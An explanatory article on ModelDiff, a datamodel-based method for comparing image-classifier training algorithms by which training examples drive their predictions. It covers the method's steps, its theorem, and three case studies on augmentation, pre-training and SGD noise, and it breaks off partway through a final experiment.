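# ModelDiff: comparing learning algorithms by how they use their training data

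## What problem does ModelDiff address, and what are datamodels?

ModelDiff is a method for comparing two ways of training a machine-learning model on the same data. It looks for features, such as a texture or a background object, that models trained one way use in their predictions and models trained the other way do not. Harshay Shah, Sung Min Park, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

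*MODELDIFF* (2022), by Shah, Park and colleagues, presents three case studies. It was released as a preprint in November 2022 and published as *ModelDiff* (2023) in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. A shorter version with one case study, *A Unified Framework for Comparing Learning Algorithms* (2022), appeared at a NeurIPS conference workshop on distribution shifts. Shah's MIT thesis (2025) has the same title and abstract as the full paper.

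### Similar accuracy, different features

Developers often judge a training recipe by the resulting model's accuracy on a test set. But models with similar accuracy can reach their answers in very different ways. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. A model's shape bias is the percentage of pictures it classifies by shape, among those where it correctly names either the shape or the texture.

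With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) reached 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet and had a shape bias of 19.5%. When Hermann and colleagues added random colour distortion, blur and noise to the training images, accuracy hardly changed, at 75.9%, but shape bias rose to 36.1%. The added distortions made a larger difference to accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes, which rose from 22.4% to 29.8%.

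Hermann and colleagues had a specific hypothesis to test and a set of pictures that separates shape from texture. For most pairs of training recipes, nobody has a hypothesis or pictures suited to testing it. Shah and colleagues wanted a method that works without them.

ModelDiff defines a *learning algorithm* as the function that turns a training set into a model. It includes the architecture, the optimiser, the initial weights, and any data augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as crops and flips). Most learning algorithms involve chance, so two runs on the same data with different random seeds give different models. The *model class* of a learning algorithm is the distribution of models it produces from randomly drawn training sets.

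Shah and colleagues compare model classes because a difference between two individual models can reflect the learning algorithm, the random seed, or both. If one network relies on texture more than another, the cause may be data augmentation or chance variation between runs. Averaging over many runs of each algorithm cancels out the random variation and leaves the differences due to the algorithm.

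### Earlier ways of comparing models

Much earlier work compares two fixed networks through their internal representations, meaning the activations of a layer across a set of inputs. These activations cannot be compared neuron by neuron, because the neurons of one network do not correspond to those of the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead finds directions in the two sets of activations that correlate as strongly as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities. Both methods give one score for the pair of layers, which does not show which feature sets them apart.

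The scores are also unreliable. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested them on BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. Under a common variant of CCA, a network's seventh layer was further from the seventh layer of another network than from any other layer of its own. CKA did better on that test but failed another, in which Ding and colleagues deleted more and more of the last layer's principal components (its main directions of variation), starting with the smallest. The CKA distance from the intact layer did not exceed the ordinary distance between two seeds until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier using that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural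 Networks* (2026) cites later work reporting that CKA also depends on the ratio of features to samples and can show spurious similarity.

Model stitching, a more practical test, joins the bottom layers of one network to the top layers of another through a small trainable layer and measures how much accuracy the combined network loses. This loss is easy to interpret, unlike a CKA score of 0.8. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found that networks of the same architecture could be joined with at most about 5% added error, even when one was trained with labels and the other without. They took this as evidence that good networks learn similar representations.

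Later work shows that a successful stitch is weak evidence that two models use the same features. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together models with very different biases, and even stitched clustered random noise into trained image networks. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, standard stitching misses these differences because it doesn't account for the changes in the input that each model ignores.

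Models can also be compared by their outputs rather than their internals, for instance by counting how often two models give the same answer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) surveys both approaches and concludes that each gives only a partial view. In particular, counting matching answers doesn't show why the models agree. Two models can both recognise a photograph of an elephant, one by its outline and the other by its skin.

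Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction, but a highlight on an elephant's flank doesn't show whether the model used the outline or the skin. Shah and colleagues also cite evidence that such maps generally don't help people tell models apart and can miss features a model has learned.

### The formal goal: a distinguishing transformation

"Feature" is hard to define, and Shah and colleagues do not try. They define instead an edit to the input that affects one model class and leaves the other alone. Let $F$ be a function that takes an input and returns an altered input, for example a photograph with a texture laid over it. Fix a class label $y_c$. The effect of $F$ on the models of algorithm $i$ is

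$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_i(F(x), y_c) - L_i(x, y_c)\big],$$

where $L_i(x, y_c)$ measures how a model from algorithm $i$ scores input $x$ for that label. The average runs over inputs and over the randomness of training. $F$ is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-*distinguishing transformation* of the first model class with respect to the second if its effect on the first is large and its effect on the second is small. The two numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the thresholds for "large" and "small".

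The label $y_c$ is the same for all inputs, whatever they show. The definition is therefore about whether the edit pushes predictions in general towards, say, "elephant", and a change that raises the score on some pictures and lowers it on others averages out. The definition covers only what the first algorithm uses and the second does not. Swapping the algorithms covers the reverse.

If someone suspects that one training recipe makes models more sensitive to texture than another, they can test this by changing the texture of the test images and measuring how much each model class's predictions change.

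By itself, the definition is too easy to satisfy. For any two different algorithms, one could craft an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice, that changes the predictions of one model class but not the other. One could also distort the images until they resemble nothing in the data and the two model classes happen to disagree. Neither would show what the models normally rely on. Shah and colleagues therefore ask for an *informative* transformation, which captures a feature that occurs naturally in the data and means something to a person.

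The extra condition is important, but no formula defines it. Shah and colleagues accept that whether a feature is meaningful is a matter of judgement. They consider a direct search futile for this reason and because the number of possible edits is enormous.

ModelDiff compares learning algorithms by how they use their training data. Suppose a test photograph shows a cat in an unusual pose. If a model relies on texture, its prediction should depend on training pictures with similar fur. If it relies on shape, its prediction should depend on pictures of animals in a similar pose. If so, we can detect that two models use different features by comparing which training examples affect their predictions. But if every training picture with that fur also showed that pose, the two models would depend on the same pictures for different reasons, and the comparison would miss the difference.

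### How to estimate a datamodel

ModelDiff measures which training examples matter using datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Datamodels*. Each datamodel is specific to one learning algorithm, one training set and one test example. It predicts how a model will do on that test example based only on which training examples the model was trained on, not their content.

For a training set $S$ of $d$ examples and a test example $x$, the procedure is as follows.

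1. Draw a random subset $S_1$ of the training set. Shah and colleagues use half of it.
2. Train a model from scratch on $S_1$ and run it on $x$. Record the *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. A positive margin means a correct answer.
3. Write the subset as a vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_1}$ of $d$ zeros and ones, with a one for each training example that was present.
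4. Repeat with fresh subsets until there are $m$ pairs of a vector and a margin.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the vector.

The regression finds the weights

$$\theta_x = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_i} - f(x, S_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 ,$$

where $f(x, S_i)$ is the margin on $x$ after training on $S_i$. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero, on the assumption that a given prediction does not depend on every training example. Cross-validation sets its strength $\lambda$ separately for each test example.

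The resulting datamodel has one weight per training example. Its predicted margin for any subset is the sum of the weights of the examples in that subset, plus a constant. If a training picture has a weight of 0.05, including it raises the predicted margin on $x$ by 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest positive weights tend to fall on similar-looking pictures of the same class, and the most negative weights on similar-looking pictures of other classes.

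The regression predicts the margin rather than whether the answer was right, because correctness alone doesn't show how close the decision was and linear regression is poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes. Without the penalty, a datamodel fit using 300,000 trained models was worse than one fit using 10,000 models and the best $\lambda$.

The same trained models work for every test example, because each can be run on the whole test set. The method still needs a large number of training runs.

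### How well datamodels predict

Surprisingly, a sum of weights can describe the training of a deep network. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then tested the datamodels on halves not used to fit them, training 100 networks on each half and averaging the margins to remove the noise of individual runs. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99.

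That figure pools many test images, and some images are easy whichever half of the training data the network is trained on, which alone raises the correlation. Ilyas and colleagues report that the linear relation also holds for individual images, and show it for three chosen at random.

Removing chosen examples is a harder test, because the resulting training sets differ greatly from random halves. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues picked groups of 10 to 1,280 training images by five rules. Some rules took the images with the highest or lowest datamodel weights, and others used other measures of influence or similarity. They retrained without each group and compared the change in margin with the datamodel's prediction, which is the sum of the removed weights. The rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite images.

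A related experiment used datamodels to estimate, for each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify that test image. For a fifth of the test images, the estimated set had fewer than 40 images, less than 0.1% of the training set. Networks retrained without the estimated set misclassified the test image in more than 90% of the 300 cases.

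This strongly supports datamodels as predictors of what happens when the training data change, at least for image classifiers of this size. Ilyas and colleagues do not expect them to be right for every training subset, because the true relation may not be linear and the number of trained models is finite.

The size of the random subsets also affects what a datamodel detects. For one test image, datamodels estimated from 10% subsets found near-duplicates in the training set that those from 50% subsets missed, while for other images the reverse was true. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that smaller subsets better reveal the influence of larger groups of examples. Shah and colleagues chose 50% because it makes the best use of each trained model, so ModelDiff's case studies analyze the data at only that level of detail.

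### Why datamodels suit the comparison

Shah and colleagues rely on two properties of datamodels. One is that the coordinates have the same meaning under every algorithm. The hundredth weight always refers to the hundredth training example, whether the model is a deep network or a decision tree, so the alignment problem that CCA and CKA address does not arise. This requires both algorithms to use the same training set. Pretraining on other data, such as ImageNet, counts as part of the algorithm, and the examples used in it have no coordinates.

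The other property, which the removal experiments tested, is that the weights predict how the model's output changes when the training data change. A pattern in the weights is therefore a pattern in the behaviour of the model class. But each weight applies to a whole training example. A large weight on a picture of a cat does not show whether the fur or the pose made the picture useful, so ModelDiff still needs a distinguishing transformation at the end to test a guess about the feature.

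*Datamodels* already contained much of the method for finding such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues treated each image's weight vector as an embedding, a point in a space with one dimension per training example. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points vary most. Each direction is a weighted combination of training examples. The images furthest along a direction shared visible traits, such as pose and colouring. When Ilyas and colleagues retrained without the training examples most important to a direction, accuracy fell on the images at its positive end and rose on those at its negative end.

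They did this for one learning algorithm at a time, and noted that the shared coordinates would allow comparisons between architectures and training methods. ModelDiff makes these comparisons by applying the same analysis to residual datamodels, the part of one algorithm's datamodels that remains after removing what they share with the other's.

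## How does ModelDiff find the differences?

ModelDiff turns two sets of datamodels into a short list of features to test. It has six steps. A computer can carry out the first four, which produce groups of test examples. In the last two, a person or a suitable tool guesses what the examples in a group have in common, and an experiment tests the guess.

### Removing what the algorithms share

First, ModelDiff estimates a datamodel for every test example under each algorithm. It then divides each datamodel by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) to give it length 1. Without this scaling, an algorithm whose models have larger margins throughout would tend to have larger weights, even if it used the training examples in the same proportions as the other algorithm.

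Step two takes one test example $x$ at a time. Write $\hat\theta_x^{(1)}$ and $\hat\theta_x^{(2)}$ for its scaled datamodels under the two algorithms. ModelDiff subtracts from the first its projection on the second, which is the part that points in the same direction:

$$\theta_x^{(1\setminus 2)} = \hat\theta_x^{(1)} - \big(\hat\theta_x^{(1)} \cdot \hat\theta_x^{(2)}\big)\,\hat\theta_x^{(2)} .$$

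The result is the *residual datamodel* of algorithm 1 with respect to algorithm 2. The number in brackets is the cosine $c$ of the angle between the two datamodels, and the residual has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. If both algorithms weight the training examples in the same proportions, the cosine is 1 and the residual is zero. If they depend on entirely different training examples, the cosine is 0 and the projection removes nothing.

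Take a training set of just three images, so that each datamodel has three weights, and two test images.

| Test image | Datamodel, algorithm 1 | Datamodel, algorithm 2 | Cosine | Residual of algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| $y$ | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | (0.6, 0, 0) |

For $x$, the projection is 0.6 times (0, 1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, 0, 0). Both algorithms use the second training image to classify $x$ and the third to classify $y$. Only algorithm 1 uses the first training image, and the residuals isolate this difference. Subtracting one datamodel directly from the other would give (0.8, −0.4, 0) for $x$, which mixes algorithm 1's use of the first image with a difference in how heavily the two algorithms use the second.

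Shah and colleagues also compute the residuals in the opposite direction, to find what algorithm 2 uses and algorithm 1 does not. For $x$ this gives (−0.48, 0.64, 0). The length is again 0.8, because it depends only on the cosine. The first entry is −0.48 even though algorithm 2 ignores the first training image, because the projection subtracts a multiple of algorithm 1's whole datamodel, including its weight on that image. The weights in the original datamodels therefore show how much each algorithm depends on a training example, but a single weight in a residual does not.

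### Finding patterns across test examples

Each residual describes a difference on one test example, and a test set can have thousands of them. Step three looks for patterns that many residuals share, using principal component analysis. The first component is the vector $u$ of length 1 that makes

$$\sum_{x} \big(\theta_x^{(1\setminus 2)} \cdot u\big)^2$$

as large as possible. Each later component does the same among vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones. (Principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the average vector. The formula omits this, which keeps the examples here simple.)

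These components are the *distinguishing training directions*. In the example, both residuals lie along the first axis, so the direction is (1, 0, 0), which represents only the first training image. Test examples with longer residuals count more in the sum, so the directions mostly reflect the examples on which the two algorithms use the training data most differently.

So far the directions are only candidates. To check that a direction $u$ matters more to algorithm 1, ModelDiff computes the *explained variance gap*

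$$\Delta(u) = \lVert \Theta^{(1)}u \rVert^2 - \lVert \Theta^{(2)}u \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\Theta^{(1)}$ is the table of algorithm 1's datamodels, with one row per test example. The first term is the sum of $(\theta_x^{(1)} \cdot u)^2$ over the test set, and the second is the same sum for algorithm 2. In the example, the first term is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$ and the second is 0, so the gap is 1.

The check is necessary because ModelDiff does the projection separately for each test example. The residual for $x$ is perpendicular to algorithm 2's datamodel for $x$, but not to its datamodels for other images. Suppose the test set also contains these two images:

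| Test image | Datamodel, algorithm 1 | Datamodel, algorithm 2 | Residual of algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| $w$ | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8) |

The first component is still (1, 0, 0), because the squared residuals add up to 1 along the first axis and 0.64 along each of the others. But algorithm 2 depends entirely on the first training image to classify $z$ and $w$. The gap is now $1.72 - 2 = -0.28$, so the first component matters more to algorithm 2 than to algorithm 1, when it should be the other way around.

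Shah and colleagues check this by plotting each direction as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of variance it explains in the two algorithms' datamodels. A useful direction explains much of the variance for one algorithm and little for the other. In the three case studies, the top 100 directions for each algorithm explained more variance in that algorithm's datamodels than in the other's.

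### From a direction to a feature

In step four, ModelDiff ranks the test examples by how well their residuals align with a direction. The top-ranked examples form the *distinguishing subpopulation*. In the two-image example, $x$ comes first with 0.8 and $y$ second with 0.6.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the examples at the bottom of the ranking can be informative too. In their earlier analysis of single algorithms, Ilyas and colleagues found that the images at opposite ends of a component either had different labels but shared a feature, or had the same label but differed in that feature.

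Step five is to name the feature. The top examples usually belong to one class, so the most obvious thing they share is the class itself. Comparing them with random test images of the same class helps to rule out the class as the feature. If the subpopulation consists of dogs, the feature should be something that most other dogs in the test set lack.

It also helps to look at the training images that contribute most to the difference. To find them, one can add up the absolute values of each image's weights across the subpopulation, separately for each algorithm, and take the difference between the two totals. In the example, the first training image has totals of 1.4 and 0, a difference of 1.4, and the second and third have differences of 0.4 and 0.2. If the images with the largest differences also show the suspected feature, the guess becomes more plausible. For photographs, CLIP, a model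 that matches images with text, can suggest words for the feature.

In step six, someone tests the guess by designing an edit that adds the feature, such as a patch or a faint overlaid pattern, and applying it to the test images. They measure how much the edit changes each model class's average confidence in the relevant label, which shows whether the edit is a distinguishing transformation.

The first four steps can't replace this experiment, because images in a subpopulation may share a background, a colour and a pose, so two people could reasonably name different features. A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the guess may be wrong or the edit may be too crude a version of the right feature.

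### What Proposition 1 proves

ModelDiff has one theorem, Proposition 1, which connects the explained variance gap to the behaviour of trained models. It describes how a model's outputs change when some training examples become more likely to appear in the training set and others less likely.

Start with random training sets that include each example with probability 1/2. Then change the probability for example $i$ to $(1+u_i)/2$, where $u_i$ is its weight in the direction $u$. Call the first distribution of training sets $D_0$ and the second $D_u$. The *sensitivity* of algorithm 1 on test example $x$ is the squared change in its expected output:

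$$s^{(1)}(x,u) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim D_u} f^{(1)}(x,S') - \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim D_0} f^{(1)}(x,S')\Big)^2 .$$

According to the proposition, if the datamodels of both algorithms predict their outputs perfectly, then

$$\Delta(u) = \sum_x s^{(1)}(x,u) - \sum_x s^{(2)}(x,u) .$$

The proof is short. If a datamodel is perfect, the expected output is a constant plus the sum of each example's weight times its probability of being included. Moving from $D_0$ to $D_u$ changes the probabilities by $u/2$, so it changes the expected output by $(\theta_x \cdot u)/2$. The constant cancels. Squaring gives

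$$s(x,u) = \tfrac{1}{4}(\theta_x \cdot u)^2 ,$$

and adding this up over the test set for each algorithm, then subtracting, gives $\Delta(u)/4$.

The published proof gives the sensitivity as $(\theta_x \cdot u)^2$, without the factor of a quarter, so with the stated probabilities the equality holds only up to a constant. This doesn't change the ranking of directions, because the factor is the same for every direction and both algorithms.

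In the two-image example, the direction (1, 0, 0) raises the first training image's probability from 1/2 to 1 and leaves the other two at 1/2. This raises algorithm 1's expected margin by 0.4 on $x$ and by 0.3 on $y$, and leaves algorithm 2's expected margins unchanged. The squared changes add up to $0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25$, a quarter of the gap of 1.

Because the proposition is about squared changes, a gap of 1 doesn't mean that any margin moves by 1. Squaring also discards the sign, so a direction that raises the margin on half the test examples and lowers it on the other half can have as large a gap as one that raises it on all of them.

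### How far the theorem applies to the procedure

The proposition assumes a perfect fit only for illustration, and real datamodels do not fit perfectly. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studies what a linear datamodel learns when the true relation is more complicated. It uses harmonic analysis to write a model's output as a sum of terms for single training examples, pairs, triples and so on. A linear datamodel has no terms for pairs or larger groups, so it will miss, for instance, a case where two training images are useful only together.

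The same expansion suggests that a good linear datamodel is enough for the proposition, even if its fit isn't perfect, when the changes in probability are small. Halving all the changes halves the effect of the single-example terms, but cuts the effect of the pair terms to a quarter and that of larger groups even further. Saunshi and colleagues found an efficient way to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting one, which could show how much the pairs and larger groups matter in a given comparison.

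The sampling also differs slightly. In the proposition, each training example is included independently, whereas Ilyas and colleagues estimate datamodels from subsets of a fixed size. This difference should hardly matter, because with 50,000 training examples, independent sampling gives subsets of about 25,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 112.

Scaling matters more, because the proposition requires datamodels that predict actual margins. Step one scales every datamodel to length 1, after which it no longer predicts the margin. The plots of explained variance probably use scaled datamodels too, since scaling comes first in the procedure, but Shah and colleagues do not say so where they describe the plots.

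With scaling, the gap compares how important a direction is to each algorithm relative to everything else that algorithm uses. Suppose that, for some image, a direction has a dot product of 0.8 with algorithm 1's scaled datamodel and 0.2 with algorithm 2's. By this measure, the direction is far more important to algorithm 1. But if algorithm 2's unscaled datamodel is ten times as long as algorithm 1's, the same change in the training data moves algorithm 2's margin 2.5 times as much as algorithm 1's. The relative comparison is arguably better for finding out which features an algorithm favours, but the proposition does not cover it.

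### Noise and blind spots

Some weaknesses of the procedure follow from its formulas, although Shah and colleagues do not discuss them. For example, estimation noise leaves residuals even when the algorithms do not differ, because two estimates of the same datamodel from separate batches of trained models will not match exactly. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the residual has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$, nearly half the length of the datamodel.

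All of an algorithm's datamodels come from the same trained models, so similar test images may have similar errors. Principal component analysis would mostly average out unrelated errors, but shared ones can look like a real pattern. The explained variance gap offers little protection, because it uses the same noisy estimates that produced the direction. Computing the gap on datamodels from a fresh batch of models would be a stricter check. Comparing an algorithm with itself, using two separate batches, would show how large a gap noise alone can produce. The published case studies do not include this self-comparison, but they do include the final edit, which is a safeguard because it measures the models' predictions directly.

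The projection can also remove real differences. If two algorithms use the same training examples in the same proportions, the residual is zero, even if one depends on them ten times as strongly. It is also zero if the weights are exactly opposite, so that every example that helps under one algorithm hurts under the other. This case is unlikely, but it shows that a small residual doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

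### What the method requires

The projection compares datamodels weight by weight, so both algorithms must start with the same training set. ModelDiff can't compare models trained on two unrelated collections of photographs. But it can compare an algorithm that uses all the training data with one that first discards blurry pictures, because the filter is part of the learning algorithm. The discarded pictures have no effect on the second algorithm's predictions.

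ModelDiff requires running both algorithms many times on parts of the training set, so two trained models are not enough. The test set must be the same for both algorithms and must contain the feature in question. For example, if no test image shows a human face, no subpopulation can reveal that one algorithm relies on faces.

Shah and colleagues note that ModelDiff could even compare a neural network with a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), because it doesn't need access to a model's internals. It also doesn't need feature labels or a prior hypothesis. Someone forms the hypothesis by looking at the subpopulations, so the result still depends on whether they recognise what the images have in common.

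## What did the three case studies find, and how strong is the evidence?

Shah and colleagues used ModelDiff to study three common choices in training an image classifier, which were whether to augment the data, whether to start from a pre-trained network, and how to set the optimiser. They identified two features in each study, and for all six, an edit to the test images affected models trained with one algorithm more than models trained with the other. This is good evidence that the algorithms differ but weaker evidence about what caused the differences, and it does not show how often ModelDiff would succeed on a new pair of algorithms.

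### The three comparisons

The augmentation study used Living17, a set of ImageNet photographs (88,400 for training and 3,400 for testing) in 17 classes, such as bears, spiders and salamanders. One algorithm trained ResNet-18 networks with standard augmentation (random horizontal flips and random crops enlarged to full size), and the other trained them on the unaltered images. Average test accuracy was 89.2% with augmentation and 81.9% without.

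The pre-training study used Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training and 5,794 test images that each combine a bird from one photograph with a background from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. A model can use the background as a shortcut, because in the training data it usually matches the type of bird. One algorithm further trained ResNet-50 networks already trained on ImageNet and reached 89.1% accuracy. The other started from random weights and reached 63.6%.

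The gap was even larger on the combination of bird and background that the models found hardest. There the pre-trained models reached 63.9% and the models trained from scratch only 5.7%. With two classes, guessing would give 50%, so the models trained from scratch were probably judging by the background. (The main text of the preprint gives 63.9% as the average accuracy of the models trained from scratch. This looks like a slip, since the appendix gives it as the pre-trained models' accuracy on the hardest combination.)

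The optimiser study trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network after each batch of training examples. The adjustments are noisy because each batch is a random sample. A higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment larger, and a smaller batch both increase the noise. The high-noise algorithm used a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 examples, and reached 93.3% accuracy. The low-noise algorithm used a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024, and reached 89.5%. Both used data augmentation.

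### The six features and their effects

On Living17, Shah and colleagues overlaid a faint spider web or yellow polka dots on the whole image. On Waterbirds, they added a yellow square, or put one of about 300 human faces in the background. On CIFAR-10, they added a small black-and-white patch or a pair of high-contrast rectangles. They measured how much each edit changed the models' confidence in one label, averaged over all test images and 500 models per algorithm.

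| Training data | Edit | Label | Larger change in confidence | Change under the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Spider web, 30% opacity | Spider | +11 (with augmentation) | +1 (without) |
| Living17 | Polka dots, 30% opacity | Salamander | +14 (with augmentation) | +2 (without) |
| Waterbirds | Yellow square, 40 pixels wide | Landbird | +12 (from scratch) | −4 (pre-trained) |
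| Waterbirds | Human face, size not stated | Landbird | up to +4 (pre-trained) | −1 (from scratch) |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-and-white patch, 6 pixels | Dog | +14 (low noise) | +9 (high noise) |
| CIFAR-10 | Rectangles, 8 pixels | Truck | +7 (low noise) | +2 (high noise) |

The preprint gives these changes in per cent, but they are presumably percentage points, because it formally defines an effect as a difference. Some are large. For example, if the 17 classes of Living17 are equally common in the test set, average confidence in "spider" should be about 6% before the edit, so a rise of 11 points nearly triples it.

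The preprint also gives different numbers for the same effect in different places. For models trained with augmentation, the spider web raises confidence by 15 points according to the introduction, 13 according to a figure caption, and 11 according to the text that specifies 30% opacity. All three give 1 point for models trained without augmentation. Similarly, captions give +9 and −2 for the yellow square, and +11 and +8 for the black-and-white patch. Different opacities and patch sizes probably explain most of this, but the preprint does not always state them. The same model class responds more strongly in every version.

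For all six edits, the gap between the two model classes widened as the overlay became stronger or the patch larger. This trend and the averaging over 500 models make a chance result unlikely.

### Cropping, spider webs and polka dots

In the augmentation study, one direction picked out spiders on webs and another salamanders with yellow dots on dark skin. Random test images of the same classes mostly lacked these features.

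Cropping is a plausible explanation. A standard random crop can keep as little as 8% of the picture, so a crop from a photograph of a spider may contain only web and still carry the label "spider". Hermann and colleagues similarly argued that random crops favour texture because they often cut off part of an object's outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. In all four architectures they tested, shape bias was lower with random crops than with fixed central crops. For ResNet-50, it was 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with central crops. Colour distortion, blur and noise raised shape bias, so the effect of augmentation depends on the type used.

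Shah and colleagues also varied the minimum crop size. According to their text, models became more sensitive to both overlays as the minimum shrank from the whole image to 8% of it. The figure caption states the opposite, that larger minimum crops increased sensitivity. The text is more likely to be right, because a minimum of 100% means no cropping, and the overlays barely affected models trained without augmentation. The text also agrees with Hermann and colleagues, who found that larger minimum crops reduce texture bias. When they added a minimum crop of 64% to their colour distortion, blur and noise, shape bias rose from 36.1% to 48.7%.

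If the text is right, this experiment is better evidence about the cause than the main comparison, which changes cropping and flipping together.

It is less clear that the salamander result is about texture, as Shah and colleagues describe it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour cues in turn instead of making models choose between conflicting cues. They found that convolutional networks, which include ResNets, rely mostly on local shape. A polka dot is both a small shape and part of a texture. The overlay does not separate the two, but it does show that the pattern affects models trained with augmentation more than models trained without it.

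### Pre-training, yellow birds and human faces

The models trained from scratch associated yellow with landbirds. Pre-training removed this association but introduced one between human faces and landbirds. Pre-trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks responded similarly to both edits, so the result is not specific to one network size.

The Waterbirds results show that pre-training can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another in the same models. Shah and colleagues relate this to earlier studies that seem to conflict. Some found that pre-training makes models more robust to spurious features, while others found that it passes on spurious correlations from the pre-training data.

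However, the pre-trained models may have learned from ImageNet only how to detect faces, and then learned from Waterbirds that faces go with landbirds. The task of separating landbirds from waterbirds comes from Waterbirds, and the Waterbirds training images with faces in the background were among those that mattered much more to the pre-trained models. Pre-training on ImageNet pictures with the people removed would test this explanation.

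The pre-trained models also differ from the others in learning rate. The main text describes all settings other than pre-training as identical, but the appendix lists a fixed learning rate of 0.005 for the pre-trained models and, for the others, an initial rate of 0.01 that is reduced every 15 epochs (passes through the training data). The optimiser study suggests that learning rates affect which features a model uses, so pre-training may not account for the whole difference. The effect of the faces is also the smallest of the six, at no more than 4 points.

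### SGD noise and simple patterns

In the optimiser study, one direction picked out two-coloured dogs and the other picked out front-facing trucks with a rectangular cab and cargo area. Both features had a larger effect on the low-noise models.

The result for dogs is the least clear-cut of the six. The black-and-white patch raised confidence in "dog" by 14 points in the low-noise models and by 9 points in the high-noise models, so both classes use the feature. A distinguishing transformation should have only a small effect on one of the classes, and 9 points is small only if the threshold is generous. The rectangles fit the definition better, with effects of 7 and 2 points.

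The dog feature may also be misnamed. Shah and colleagues call it a black-and-white texture, but they describe the patch as loosely resembling a dog's nose, so a model that recognises noses by their shape could also respond to it.

Another experiment measured how the two edits changed predictions for all ten classes at high, medium and low noise. According to the text, lower noise again makes models more sensitive to the features, but according to the figure caption, the high-noise models are more sensitive on average across all classes. Both could be true if the edits shift the high-noise models' predictions for many classes but raise their confidence in "dog" and "truck" less than they do for low-noise models, or the caption could be wrong.

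Other research supports a link between low learning rates and simple cues. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks at a range of learning rates. The networks gave the most shape-based answers at the highest rate that trained reliably, and the most texture-based answers at the lowest. They suggest that the noise from a high learning rate may act like noise added to the images. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reported that high learning rates made models more robust to spurious correlations across several datasets, architectures and training schemes.

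Hermann and colleagues kept the batch size at 256, so it cannot explain the change in their experiment. The CIFAR-10 study changed the learning rate and batch size together. Its high-noise algorithm also lowered the learning rate during training, while the low-noise one kept it fixed, so the study does not show which setting made the difference. Its results also do not amount to a simple preference for texture over shape, because a rectangle is a shape. Shah and colleagues instead cite a theory that the learning rate affects how much networks memorise patterns that are easy to fit but generalise badly.

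### Checks on the named features

In all six cases, Shah and colleagues found the suspected feature in the training images whose influence differed most between the two algorithms. For example, training images with web-like patterns strongly influenced predictions on the images of spiders with webs, but only in models trained with augmentation.

This check uses the same datamodels that produced the subpopulations, so errors in the datamodels could affect both. For the dogs, the researchers also used the check to form their hypothesis. The CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers could not settle on one feature by looking at the test images. They proposed black-and-white texture after finding that black-and-white training images from other classes influenced the low-noise models.

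For Waterbirds, ModelDiff also used CLIP to name the features automatically. It computed how well each of about 20,000 common English words matched the images in a subpopulation, subtracted how well the word matched the dataset as a whole, and kept the words with the largest difference. The top words included "yellow", "canary" and "lemon" for one subpopulation, and "florists", "florist" and "faces" for the other.

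The CLIP result makes it less likely that the researchers saw only what they hoped to see. But it shows what the images have in common, which may not be what the classifiers use, and a person still had to choose "faces" over "florist" before designing the edit.

### Differences that predictions alone would miss

A simpler method would be to look for a pattern in the test images on which the two algorithms give different answers. To test whether ModelDiff adds anything to this method, Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only test images for which both algorithms had the same most common prediction. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each original direction and its counterpart in the repeated analysis.

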